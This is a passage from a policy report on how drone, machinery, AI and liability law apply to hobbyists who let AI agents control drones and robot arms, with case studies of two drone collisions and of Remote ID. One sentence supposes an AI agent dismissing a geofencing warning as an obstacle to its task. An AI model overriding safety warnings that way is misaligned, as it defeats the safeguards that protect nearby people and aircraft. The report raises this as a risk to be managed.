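| Taking over from software | Left to the guidelines | The pilot must be able to direct the drone |
| Out of sight | Not allowed | Only with a waiver |

Part 107 lets software fly the drone as long as a certified pilot remains in charge. It also lets an uncertified person handle the controls if a certified pilot supervises and can take direct control immediately. This supervision rule is a good model for an AI agent, which is in much the same position as a beginner with an instructor.

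The white-car flight would still have been difficult to make legally under Part 107. Besides the line-of-sight rule, Part 107 limits flights over people and moving vehicles. A drone may pass over traffic only if it meets one of the FAA's safety categories, and sustained flight above moving vehicles is prohibited outside a closed site. Whether Dimensional's drone complied with these limits depends on where it flew in relation to the cars and whether the company had a waiver, neither of which Yadav reports.

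The safety categories are among the few drone rules that measure harm directly. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People*, a 2019 proposal, set out three of them, and the agency adopted the main limits in 2021. The first covers drones of up to 250 grams. A drone in the second must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) would. The third raises that limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but restricts where the drone can fly. In the second and third categories, rotors must not be able to cut skin.

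A 900-gram drone that falls from 30 metres lands with up to 265 joules of kinetic energy, nearly eight times the higher limit. It won't transfer all of that energy to a person it hits, particularly if it crumples. The FAA wanted manufacturers to make use of this, so they can choose a softer body, a lower speed or a parachute if they can show that the design works. The same test would suit a drone with an AI agent on board, because the injury doesn't depend on what was steering. But few hobbyists who build a drone at home could supply the evidence the test requires, which normally comes from a manufacturer.

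Individuals can apply for waivers, but they have to make a safety case. By the end of 2017, the FAA had received 4,837 requests to fly at night, which then needed a waiver. It had granted 1,233 and rejected 2,256, most of them for leaving out necessary information. A request to let an AI agent fly out of sight over a city would need much more explanation than one to fly after dusk.

### Part 108 and flights out of sight

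The FAA wants to replace most of those individual approvals with a standing rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. The proposal, published on 7 August 2025, drew more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). The rule is still not final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory review office had held the final rule since 10 July, and that the statutory deadline was 7 December. The FAA had already missed the deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

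Under the proposed Part 108, a hobbyist who keeps the drone in sight and meets the other conditions of section 44809 would carry on as before. One who wants to fly out of sight could apply for a permit, which would be a new option. This reading reconciles summaries of the proposal that seem to disagree about hobbyists. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, places recreational flights outside the proposal's scope, and Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) calls flights under section 44809 exempt, but the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists recreation among the uses that could get a permit.

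Few operators are likely to take this route. They would need FAA approval for the flying area and would have to take off from a designated place with controlled access. The drone would have to pass its manufacturer's tests against industry standards. Operators would also have to record every flight and use an approved service to keep the drone away from other drones. EAA's *Drone Regulations* (2025), an analysis by an association of recreational pilots, predicts that operators will need to invest considerably to comply.

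GetFPV's *FAA BVLOS NPRM* (2025) also lists a government security check and equipment that keeps working after a lightning strike among the proposal's requirements, and warns that the proposal may exclude home-built drones. GetFPV has an interest in the outcome because it sells parts to people who build drones, but the FAA's summary supports the general complaint that the proposal suits delivery companies with compliance departments much better than people who build their own drones.

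In one respect, Part 108 would fit AI agents better than the hobby rules do. It would rely less on a pilot watching the drone and more on tested aircraft, traffic services and a flight coordinator, who would step in when necessary and would not need a pilot's certificate. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) describes the aim of automation as reducing "reliance on individual decisions and actions". Section 44809 relies almost entirely on the decisions of one flyer, an approach that costs the hobbyist very little money but works only while the flyer is outside, watching the drone and able to take over.

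## Drone identification, enforcement and collisions

In two of the best-documented American collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft, the hobbyist flying the drone had stopped watching it, breaking the requirement to keep it in sight. Neither flight involved an AI agent, but someone who hands the flying to an agent may easily stop watching too.

### A Black Hawk near Staten Island

On the evening of 21 September 2017, a man in Brooklyn flew a DJI Phantom 4 over the water towards Hoffman Island, about 2.5 miles away. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, he could not see the drone and followed it on a tablet map. He pressed the return-to-home button, and the drone was flying itself back when it hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the sea. The helicopter's pilot saw the drone but had no time to avoid it.

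The drone left a 1½-inch dent in a main rotor blade and cracked a window frame and part of the helicopter's outer covering. The four crew members landed safely. The drone's owner waited half an hour, then assumed it had crashed in the water. Five days later he bought another drone. He learned of the collision when the NTSB contacted him.

He had flown 38 times in the previous 30 days, and he knew that he should stay below 400 feet and away from airports, and that helicopters often flew in the area. But he had never heard of temporary flight restrictions, which are short-term FAA bans on flying in a particular area. Two were in force that evening, for the United Nations General Assembly and a presidential visit, and both prohibited model aircraft. He relied on DJI's app to check whether he could fly, and it showed no warning. He also broke the rules on keeping the drone in sight and staying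 clear of crewed aircraft.

Investigators traced the drone's owner through the serial number on a motor that had lodged in the helicopter. DJI's sales records linked the number to him because he had bought the drone directly from the company. He had once registered with the FAA, but any registration number on the drone's body was lost with it. The same method would probably have failed with a home-built drone whose motors came from a general parts shop.

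The NTSB blamed the drone's collision with a Black Hawk on the deliberate flight out of sight, and listed the owner's incomplete knowledge of the rules as a contributing cause. It did not mention a penalty. AOPA's *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision* said it was still unclear what action the FAA might take, and there seems to be no public record of a later penalty.

### A water bomber at the Palisades fire

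On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He was curious and worried about a friend's home, according to AvBrief's *Drone Operator in Super Scooper Collision Jailed*. The drone flew at least 2,500 metres, and he lost sight of it before it struck a Canadian Super Scooper, a water-dropping firefighting aircraft with two people on board.

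The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* reports that the drone left a hole of about three by six inches in the Super Scooper's left wing, which cost at least $65,169 to repair. The collision also temporarily stopped all aerial firefighting at the Palisades fire, as FLYING's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty* reports, and put the aircraft out of service for a week.

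Akemann had broken the line-of-sight rule and an FAA ban on drones near the fires. The official account doesn't say whether he knew about the ban, though he told the court he should have realised that flying near an active fire was irresponsible. It also doesn't say how the FBI, which led the investigation, found him.

The man who flew a drone into a firefighting aircraft during the Palisades Fire pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home confinement, fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $150,000 in restitution, according to KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*. Prison is unusual for this offence, and Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to deter others.

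AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs just under 250 grams with its standard battery, so a recreational flyer doesn't have to register it. The exemption makes sense for a drone that might fall on someone, but in a mid-air collision most of the speed comes from the aircraft. If the Super Scooper was flying at 60 metres per second, the energy of its collision with a hovering 250-gram drone would have been ½ × 0.25 × 60² = 450 joules. That is 16 times the energy of the same drone hitting a stationary object at 15 metres per second.

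### What Remote ID broadcasts

Remote ID is a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Since September 2023 the FAA has required it for drones that must be registered. Anyone nearby can read the signal with a phone app. *Brennan v. Dickson* (Pillard, 2022) and *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* (eCFR) list what each type of equipment must send.

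| Information | Drone with built-in Remote ID | Home-built drone with an add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The drone's serial number | The module's serial number |
| Drone's position, height and speed | Yes | Yes |
| Where to look for the flyer | Position of the controls throughout the flight | Take-off point |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | No |
| Flyer's name or address | No | No |
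| Software flying the drone | No | No |

For a home-built drone, the hobbyist buys a Remote ID module whose maker has declared to the FAA that it meets the standard, then adds the module's serial number to the FAA registration. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, a recreational flyer can move one module between several drones as long as the registration lists each one.

The flyer must check the module before take-off, keep the drone in sight, and land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* places these duties on "the person manipulating the flight controls", which fits poorly when an AI model chooses each move. An agent won't detect a failed broadcast unless the builder connects the module to the agent framework. Connecting the module to a limiter that lands the drone automatically would be safer.

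Drones don't need Remote ID indoors, inside a netted enclosure, or at a field the FAA has approved as a "recognized identification area". Model-aviation associations and schools can apply for this status. The drone and the flyer must both stay inside the area, and the flyer must be able to see the drone. People at a club field can see who is flying, which is why the field can do without Remote ID and why it is a good place to test a hobby agent.

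Models under 250 grams are also exempt, according to the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Updates on Remote Identification*, unless the owner has listed them on an FAA registration. A hobbyist could therefore build an agent-controlled drone light enough to fly in a park without broadcasting anything.

### Does it invade the flyer's privacy?

Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule. He argued that making drone flyers broadcast their location violated the Fourth Amendment because it amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant.

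The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Judge Pillard wrote that people almost always fly drones in public, where they can't reasonably expect their location to stay private. The broadcast contains no name, and the FAA may match a serial number to a registered owner only when necessary for enforcement. The court also rejected Brennan's complaints about how the FAA made the rule.

That reply is convincing for someone flying in a public park, but less so for someone in a back garden, whose broadcast reveals where they live. The court did not rule on that situation, or on police using Remote ID to track a person's movements over time, because Brennan hadn't shown that either had happened to him or was about to.

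Pillard also relied on the fact that the rule did not provide for storing broadcasts so that officials could search them later. Since then, FAA-funded researchers have collected Remote ID data from 166 sensors at 64 locations to study traffic, as DroneXL (2026) reports. Nothing suggests that they tracked individuals. But the network shows that long-term collection is practical, so protection against such searches depends more on policy than on technical difficulty.

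The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so the ruling does little to protect flyers from strangers. Anyone with the app can find and approach a teenager flying alone. The FAA has said that flyers may eventually be able to broadcast a temporary session number instead of a serial number, but the broadcast would still show where they are standing. Public access also lets people find the operator of a drone that is following them without waiting for the police. Showing the flyer's position only to police would protect the teenager but remove that option.

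### What the police could do with it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the tribal, state and local police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given them few resources. The FAA was developing a system for looking up a drone's registration, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that would connect to it, but neither had a plan or timeline for release.

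An officer could use a drone's broadcast to find the flyer. But if the flyer had already left, the officer needed the FAA to identify the owner. During the wave of reported drones over the Northeast in late 2024, local police still couldn't search the registrations themselves, according to Fox News.

The FAA has since built the look-up system. In January 2026 the agency showed GAO that authorized users could retrieve registrations and flight permissions, and Homeland Security agencies can now use the system. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, the agency that investigated the Palisades collision, chose not to take part and has no direct access. GAO's recommendation on the Homeland Security app was still open, and the department's target date of August 2025 had passed.

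GAO considers its recommendation on helping local police to be fulfilled because the FAA demonstrated an app at a public-safety drone conference in March 2026. The demonstration is weak evidence that an officer in an ordinary town would know what to do.

### Registrations, compliance and sightings

In November 2025 the FAA had 371,334 recreational flyers on its register, along with 453,635 commercial drones and 12,544 paper registrations, mostly for large drones. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives the total as 837,513 "drones", but it counts each recreational flyer once, however many drones they own.

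The recreational figure had fallen by 31% from 538,172 in May 2022. Some people probably let their registration expire when they gave up the hobby, and others probably bought drones under 250 grams, which hobbyists don't have to register. Some may be ignoring the rule. The FAA had also issued 1,226,168 certificates for its recreational safety test, more than three for every registered hobbyist. Certificates don't expire, and people with drones under 250 grams need one too, so the gap doesn't show how many flyers are breaking the law.

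The Remote ID sensors provide better evidence of how people fly. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* summarises the researchers' 2025 report, which found that 92.6% of flights stayed within half a nautical mile (926 metres) of the operator. The researchers took this as a sign that most flyers could see their drones. That seems generous, because a small drone is very hard to see beyond 370 metres, and only about 76% of the data came from drones within that distance.

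Near airports, the FAA publishes a map showing the maximum height in each square at which it will approve a flight without further review. 58% of flights there went above that height. DroneXL calls this a compliance problem, and it probably is, but some flyers may have had special permission to go higher.

The sensors can't detect drones that don't broadcast, including many home-built ones and any whose owner has disabled Remote ID. Like model rocketry's safety record, the data therefore leaves out the people most likely to break the rules.

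Sightings can include those people but are much less reliable. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn’t the Same as Competent* cites 1,860 reports to the FAA in the past year, or about five a day, compared with about six a day in 2019. The drop is weak evidence of improvement because a sighting is only a report from someone who believes they saw a drone, often for a second or two from a moving aircraft. In April 2026, a United flight reported a drone strike, but no physical evidence of one turned up.

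Publicity can also prompt people to report drone sightings. In December 2024, federal agencies said that more than 5,000 tips about drones over the Northeast had yielded about 100 leads, and that people had mistaken aeroplanes, helicopters and stars for drones.

Real drones also go unseen. Nearly half of the sensor data came from hovering drones, and pilots notice movement far more easily than a small stationary object. The drone that hit the Black Hawk had been in the air for almost nine minutes, in airspace closed for the president's visit. Levin reports in *Drone’s ease piercing of NY ‘no-fly’ zone underscores risks* that it entered undetected. So the number of sightings could rise or fall without any change in how dangerously people fly.

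### DJI removes its flight barriers

For years DJI's drones had geofencing, software that compares a drone's position with a map and limits flight in restricted areas. Owners could unlock some of these areas through a verified DJI account, but needed DJI's approval for others.

In January 2025, four days after the Palisades collision, DJI announced that it was replacing its geofencing barriers in the United States with warnings that a flyer could dismiss. The company argued that the operator is responsible for flying legally and that Remote ID gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules. The FAA had never required geofencing, so DJI didn't need its permission.

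DJI had some good reasons. Its barriers sometimes stopped firefighters and other authorized users, and they hadn't prevented Akemann's flight. But a barrier can stop a person who doesn't know about a flight restriction, while Remote ID only helps find them afterwards.

The Black Hawk case had already shown that a manufacturer could switch this safeguard off. DJI's app normally warned about temporary flight restrictions and limited flight in those areas. In August 2017, a fault prevented some authorized users from unlocking their drones, so DJI turned the feature off until October without telling its customers. The man in Brooklyn was relying on it weeks after the shutdown, although NTSB doubted that it would have helped him because his tablet had no mobile data connection.

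DJI makes more than 96% of the drones that the Remote ID sensors detect. Its geofencing could therefore reach more drones than any club could, but DJI alone could also end it with an update. A voluntary safeguard is still worth having, but a regulator that depends on it should require the manufacturer to keep it, or at least to announce any change well in advance.

Replacing barriers with warnings matters even more when an AI agent is flying the drone. Unlike a barrier, which applies no matter who gives the command, a warning works only if a person reads it. It might appear on a phone that nobody is looking at, or the agent might dismiss it as an obstacle to the task.

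### Mandatory legal action and quick settlements

Until 2026 the FAA often responded to careless drone flying with education if the flyer was willing to follow the rules in future. It fined few flyers. FAA (2026) lists fines for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, although the maximum is $75,000 per violation. The agency also suspended or revoked eight pilots' licences in 2025, one of them because a drone became entangled with a paraglider and forced an emergency landing.

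None of the people fined had a commercial drone certificate or had registered the drone as required, according to DroneXL (2026). Even if only one sighting in 20 involved a violation, there would be about 93 violations a year, far more than those fines covered.

On 21 January 2026 the FAA made legal action mandatory when a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or helps someone commit another crime. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026) reports that the new policy covers all drone operations, while the previous special policy covered only certified pilots. The association represents crop-dusting pilots, who fly low enough to encounter drones, and it welcomed the change.

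Mandatory action creates more work for an agency that was already slow. The largest of the 18 fines was for a flight near firefighting aircraft in April 2023, and the FAA took at least 20 months to impose it. In April 2026 the agency introduced a quick settlement process called DETER. Federal Register (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The FAA investigates and sends the flyer a notice that describes the violation and offers a reduced fine or suspension.
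2. The flyer has 10 days to accept, pay the fine and complete any other corrective action.
3. Accepting means admitting the violation and giving up any right to appeal.
4. A flyer who refuses goes through the ordinary process, in which the FAA may add further charges.

Only individuals with no previous drone violation can use DETER, and they can use it only once. It excludes armed drones, offences involving alcohol or drugs, flights connected with other crimes, breaches of presidential flight restrictions and especially serious conduct. The FAA chooses where and when to offer it, beginning with events such as the 2026 World Cup. AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary for airport executives, says the agency needed a simpler process because it has limited staff to oversee a large number of drone flights.

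A small, prompt fine may well deter people better than a large one two years later, but the FAA has not published results that would show whether it does. Ten days is also a short time for a hobbyist to find a lawyer, and the risk of extra charges could push someone with a good defence to settle. Penalties do little to deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule, like the man in Brooklyn.

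### The broadcast finds a person, not a cause

Remote ID would work fairly well for hobby agents if the only aim were to find the owner, because a drone broadcasts the same information whether a person or an OpenClaw agent is controlling it.

But police who go to the broadcast location may find nobody there. If an agent on an office computer launches a drone by itself, as in Dimensional's security experiment, the control station may be unattended. A module broadcasts only the take-off point, which the owner may have left. Police would then have to rely on the registration to find the owner.

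Finding the owner also doesn't explain why the drone crashed. In the Black Hawk case, the flyer gave investigators the flight logs from his tablet, which showed when he had pressed the return-to-home button and what the drone did next. With an AI agent, investigators would also need to know which model was running, what the owner had asked it to do, which commands it sent and whether a limiter had blocked any. A provider might have some of those records. If the model ran on the owner's computer, the only copy could be there, and the owner would have a reason to delete it.

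The Remote ID rules don't require anyone to keep such a log, and the items the Federal Register lists for a DETER notice don't include the software flying the drone. If the same faulty software fork caused 20 violations in 20 cities, the FAA could settle all of them without noticing the connection.

Adding the software's name to the broadcast would help only a little, because an owner could enter a false name and a fork might keep the original's name. Investigators would learn much more from a log stored on the drone that the agent could not edit. The log would also reveal less to strangers than a broadcast does, because nobody could read it without having the drone.

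## European law when the builder is also the user

Finding the owner of a machine that hurt someone is of limited use unless the owner already had a legal duty. Product law puts most duties on sellers, and hobbyists don't sell what they build. But several EU laws define their terms broadly enough to cover some people who build only for themselves.

| Law | When it applies | A person who builds only for their own use |
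|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Covered as a manufacturer, unless they only modified a machine they own |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Exempt as a user, possibly covered as a developer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most of the rest from 11 December 2027 | Not covered |
| Product Liability Directive | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Not covered |
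| Drone rules | Since 31 December 2020 | Covered |

### Building a machine and modifying one

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It defines a machine, roughly, as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, joined together for a specific application. A motorized arm with a gripper fits that definition. The regulation excludes weapons, road vehicles, and most household appliances; a separate electrical safety law covers those appliances.

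The regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Putting into service just means using it for the first time, and the definition does not mention business. A person who prints the parts of an arm, bolts on some motors and runs it in the spare room is therefore a manufacturer. Before the first run, that person must:

- assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse;
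- design the arm to meet the regulation's health and safety requirements;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- sign a declaration of conformity and attach a CE mark, the maker's statement that the machine meets EU rules.

The 2006 directive already covered people who built for their own use, so this is not a new burden, just a little-known one.

The regulation is much more lenient towards hobbyists who modify a machine than towards those who build one. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" normally takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a non-professional who modifies their own machine for their own use is exempt. A hobbyist could therefore buy a finished arm, remove its speed limit and let an AI agent control it without writing any documentation, while a more careful hobbyist who built a weaker arm from scratch would have to write all the required documents.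 The exemption sensibly lets people alter their own property, but it applies regardless of how hard the arm can hit someone.

Kits are harder to classify. A maker can sell an arm as "partly completed machinery", which has no specific application until someone builds it into something else. The Commission's guide to the 2006 directive puts industrial robots without a tool in this category. A buyer who adds a gripper to such an arm is completing it, not modifying it, and probably becomes the manufacturer. A buyer can tell from the paperwork which kind of arm it is, because a finished machine comes with a declaration of conformity and a partly completed one with a declaration of incorporation.

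National authorities mostly check goods on sale and are unlikely to inspect a robot arm in someone's home. For a hobbyist, these duties will matter mainly after an injury, when a lawyer asks to see the risk assessment.

### The AI Act exempts users, not developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act's exclusion for purely personal activity covers only the duties of people who use AI systems.

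Developers, whom the Act calls "providers" whether or not they run any servers, have no such exclusion. They include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that an organisation or person who develops a system and then uses it has both roles. The guidelines are not binding, and their examples are companies and public bodies. A hobbyist could also argue that connecting a downloaded model to a free framework is not development.

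For a robot arm, the argument has little practical effect. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

The first condition is easy to meet, because a component whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component, even when its purpose is convenience. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of fuel-saving software in a household gas appliance, which is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a model that steers a robot arm next to people is also a safety component.

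The second condition is usually not met, because makers can assess most machines themselves. Outside assessment is compulsory for a short list that includes "self-evolving" machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A hobbyist who used such a system as a limiter would face the most demanding procedure, while one who wrote a fixed speed cap in ordinary code would not. This incentive to use a fixed cap is reasonable, since a fixed cap is also much easier to test. It is debatable whether a downloaded model whose parameters never change counts as self-evolving.

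In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by a German body that works on safety standards, describes the change as a late amendment that "long remained contentious". The change did not delay the Machinery Regulation itself, which still starts to apply in January 2027 according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a list kept by a compliance-software company. The new machinery rules may therefore apply for up to 18 months without the AI requirements meant to go with them.

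The Act may apply differently to a drone that looks for people by their faces, because its separate list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Read literally, the Act could impose the developer's duties from December 2027 on a hobbyist who builds such a drone. A stalker would ignore those duties, and data protection law is a more realistic constraint because its exemption for household activities is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera because it also filmed the street.

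### Free software and open-weight models

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open-source work. The broadest exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The European Commission applies the rules for AI systems to AI agents, so a free and open-source agent framework can qualify for the exemption.

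Makers of open-source general-purpose models get a narrower exemption. According to *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy BDO, they need not keep technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The waived duties would not have required them to test the model on a motor. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The licence must also be genuinely open, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model even if anyone can download it.

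The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products and software that someone supplies commercially. It doesn't cover a home-made robot that never leaves the house, or free software whose developers don't try to make money from it. Those developers can accept donations as long as they don't aim for a profit. The Act does apply if they charge for the software or use it to sell a paid service.

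The duties are lighter for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they can't be fined if they don't. A company that sells a finished robot has the full duties, including for the free components inside it. It must control who can access the product, fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years, and report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. The missing ownership check in DJI's vacuums would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

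The Act does not help when a volunteer project's sample code leaves out the limiter, as ZeroClaw's did. The volunteers are outside its scope, and even if they were covered, it would not be a security flaw for an arm to move too quickly on commands from its owner's agent.

### A guest with a broken wrist

Suppose in 2027 someone in Germany buys a newly made, finished robot arm, downloads an open-weight model and connects the two with a free framework. When a guest reaches for a cup, the arm swings round at full speed and breaks the guest's wrist.

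The guest would first look at the new Product Liability Directive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The guest has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product.

The guest has a strong claim against the arm's maker if the arm ignored its own force limit. The claim is weaker if the arm worked perfectly and obeyed a bad command, but courts must consider foreseeable use. A company that advertises an arm for AI agents should expect some bad commands, so the lack of a built-in speed cap looks more like a defect. The maker can't reduce its liability to the guest merely because the hobbyist was also careless. It has a good defence if the hobbyist disabled a working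 limit, since the defect probably didn't exist when the arm was sold. If the maker is outside the EU, the guest can claim from the importer.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the framework's volunteer developers are not liable under it. If the arm's maker had installed the framework at the factory, the maker would be liable for the framework's faults.

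The guest's claim against the model's maker is the least certain. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers may be acting commercially, and a model with a restrictive licence may not count as open source. But the guest would have to show that a general-purpose model was defective because it mishandled an arm its maker had never seen. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Even so, the guest would struggle if the hobbyist kept no log of the commands the model sent to the arm.

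Under the Product Liability Directive, a person who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer, but only by supplying it commercially or putting it into service. The directive defines putting into service as first use "in the course of a commercial activity", a condition missing from the Machinery Regulation's definition. A hobbyist who builds a robot arm for personal use can therefore be its manufacturer under the regulation's safety rules but not under the directive's strict liability rules.

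Ning and Ding (2026) argue in *Beyond Tools and Persons* that product liability law presumes manufacturers control their creations, and that machines which adapt by themselves undermine this presumption. The guest would face a problem even if the arm had learned nothing, because no company ever controlled the combination of arm, framework and model. Ning and Ding propose stricter liability for robot arms, centred on the manufacturer, but this would not help much when the hobbyist put the parts together.

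### Negligence and household insurance

The hobbyist's own liability comes from national law, which varies widely. In Germany, the guest generally has to show that the hobbyist was at fault. Running the arm at full speed within the guest's reach, with no speed cap or stop button, would be good evidence of fault. German law also allows claims for breaking a statute meant to protect other people, so a hobbyist who built the arm from scratch might be liable for skipping the risk assessment.

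The same guest would have an easier case in France, where the person in control of an object is liable for harm it causes, even without fault. If a moving object touched the victim, courts presume that it caused the harm. The European Commission proposed rules to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove across the EU, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In practice, an insurer would probably pay the guest. Many German households have private liability insurance, which is voluntary, and French home insurance usually includes similar cover. These policies generally cover carelessness but not deliberate harm. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the arm's maker, and can more easily afford the experts than the guest can.

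Household cover has gaps that matter for hobby agents:

- A policy often excludes claims between people it insures, so a child who lives in the house may have less protection than a guest.
- Policies commonly exclude motor vehicles. EU law requires separate motor insurance for land vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kilograms, which could include a large home-built rover.
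- Drones often need their own cover. Germany requires liability insurance for all of them, whatever their weight.

Few household insurance policies were written with AI agents in mind. An owner who plans to leave a robot arm running overnight should first ask the insurer to say in writing whether the policy covers it.

US law is simpler for the builder. It has no general equivalent of the CE mark, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after a product has reached the market. Companies must report dangerous defects to the commission within 24 hours, but someone who builds an arm for their own use has no such duty. The guest would rely on state law and would have to prove that the hobbyist was negligent, because strict liability generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products. Homeowner's insurance normally covers such claims and often pays a guest's smaller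 medical bills regardless of fault.

### Home-built drones and model clubs

The EU's drone rules do far more to prevent accidents than its liability law does, and they explicitly cover people who build their own drones. They define a "privately built" drone as one made for the builder's own use, excluding drones assembled from a single ready-made kit. Most hobby flights fall in the "open" category, which needs no advance permission but requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and within 120 metres of the ground.

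A privately built drone under 250 grams and slower than 19 metres per second can fly close to people. A heavier one, up to 25 kilograms, must stay away from anyone not involved in the flight and at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. Its pilot must pass an online test.

A drone's operator must register if the drone weighs 250 grams or more, if it could transfer more than 80 joules to a person it hits, or if it carries a camera and isn't a toy. A 240-gram racing drone reaches 80 joules at about 26 metres per second, so the operator of one that flies faster must register even though it weighs less than 250 grams.

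The rules also require the pilot to be able to keep control of the aircraft, except when the radio link fails or the aircraft is a free-flight model. They define an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot cannot intervene, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency does not allow such operations in the open category. An AI agent may fly the drone if a person can take over. The US hobby exception does not explicitly require this.

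Under Article 16 of the EU's drone operating rules, a national aviation authority can authorize a model aircraft club or association to operate under its own procedures. In return, the club must tell its pilots the conditions, help them become competent, act when it learns that someone has broken the rules, and give the authority documents on request. Germany's DMFV, a large model-flying association, has an authorization that allows members with the right training to fly above 120 metres.

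Article 16 delegates more strongly than the American system does. A US flyer can pick an association's guidelines without joining it, so the association may not know the flyer exists. An Article 16 authorization covers only flights within the club's framework, and the club can lose it by tolerating dangerous members. The authorization is valid in only one country, and someone flying alone in a field remains under the ordinary rules.

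A club that wanted to fly aircraft controlled by AI agents could propose its own procedures, perhaps a tested limiter and a second person holding an override, and the authority could approve them without new legislation. Someone who builds a robot arm has no such option, because the Machinery Regulation requires the same paperwork from that person as from a factory, and no robotics club can take on any of it on the builder's behalf.

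## The cases compared, with rules tested on three home projects

A safety rule for a hobby machine can restrict a component, an AI model, a whole device, the person in charge or the place of use. The cases covered so far used different combinations of these, with very different results.

| Case | Where the rule acts | Who enforces it | What a non-member or evader faces | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
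| Voice-controlled rifle | Model | OpenAI | Loss of the account, then a choice of other models | Poor: the builder kept the rifle |
| DJI vacuums and Yarbo mowers | Device, through the maker's servers | The maker, under pressure from publicity | A login that opens only their own machine | Fair: repairs ended the known access, but outsiders exposed the flaws |
| ZeroClaw's limiter | Device | The owner | Nothing | Poor: no record from real homes |
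| openpilot and its forks | Device and person | comma.ai, with NHTSA overseeing products on sale | A ban from comma.ai's servers | Unclear: too few miles and patchy crash reports |
| Model rocketry | Component, person and place | Associations, landowners and fire marshals | No club launch or club insurance; fire codes in many states | Good for small models, though the number of flights is an estimate |
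| Rocket-propellant permits | Component and person | ATF, until 2009 | Federal charges | Unclear: no sign of a large rise in misuse after the permits ended |
| US recreational drone rules | Person and place | FAA | Loss of the hobby exception, and fines | Mixed: most tracked drones stay near their operators, but many near airports fly too high |
| Remote ID | Device | FAA and police | Fines, if anyone finds the flyer | Poor so far: few local police could use it |
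| European model-flying clubs | Person and place | Aviation authorities, through clubs | The ordinary drone rules | Unclear: no accident rates to compare |
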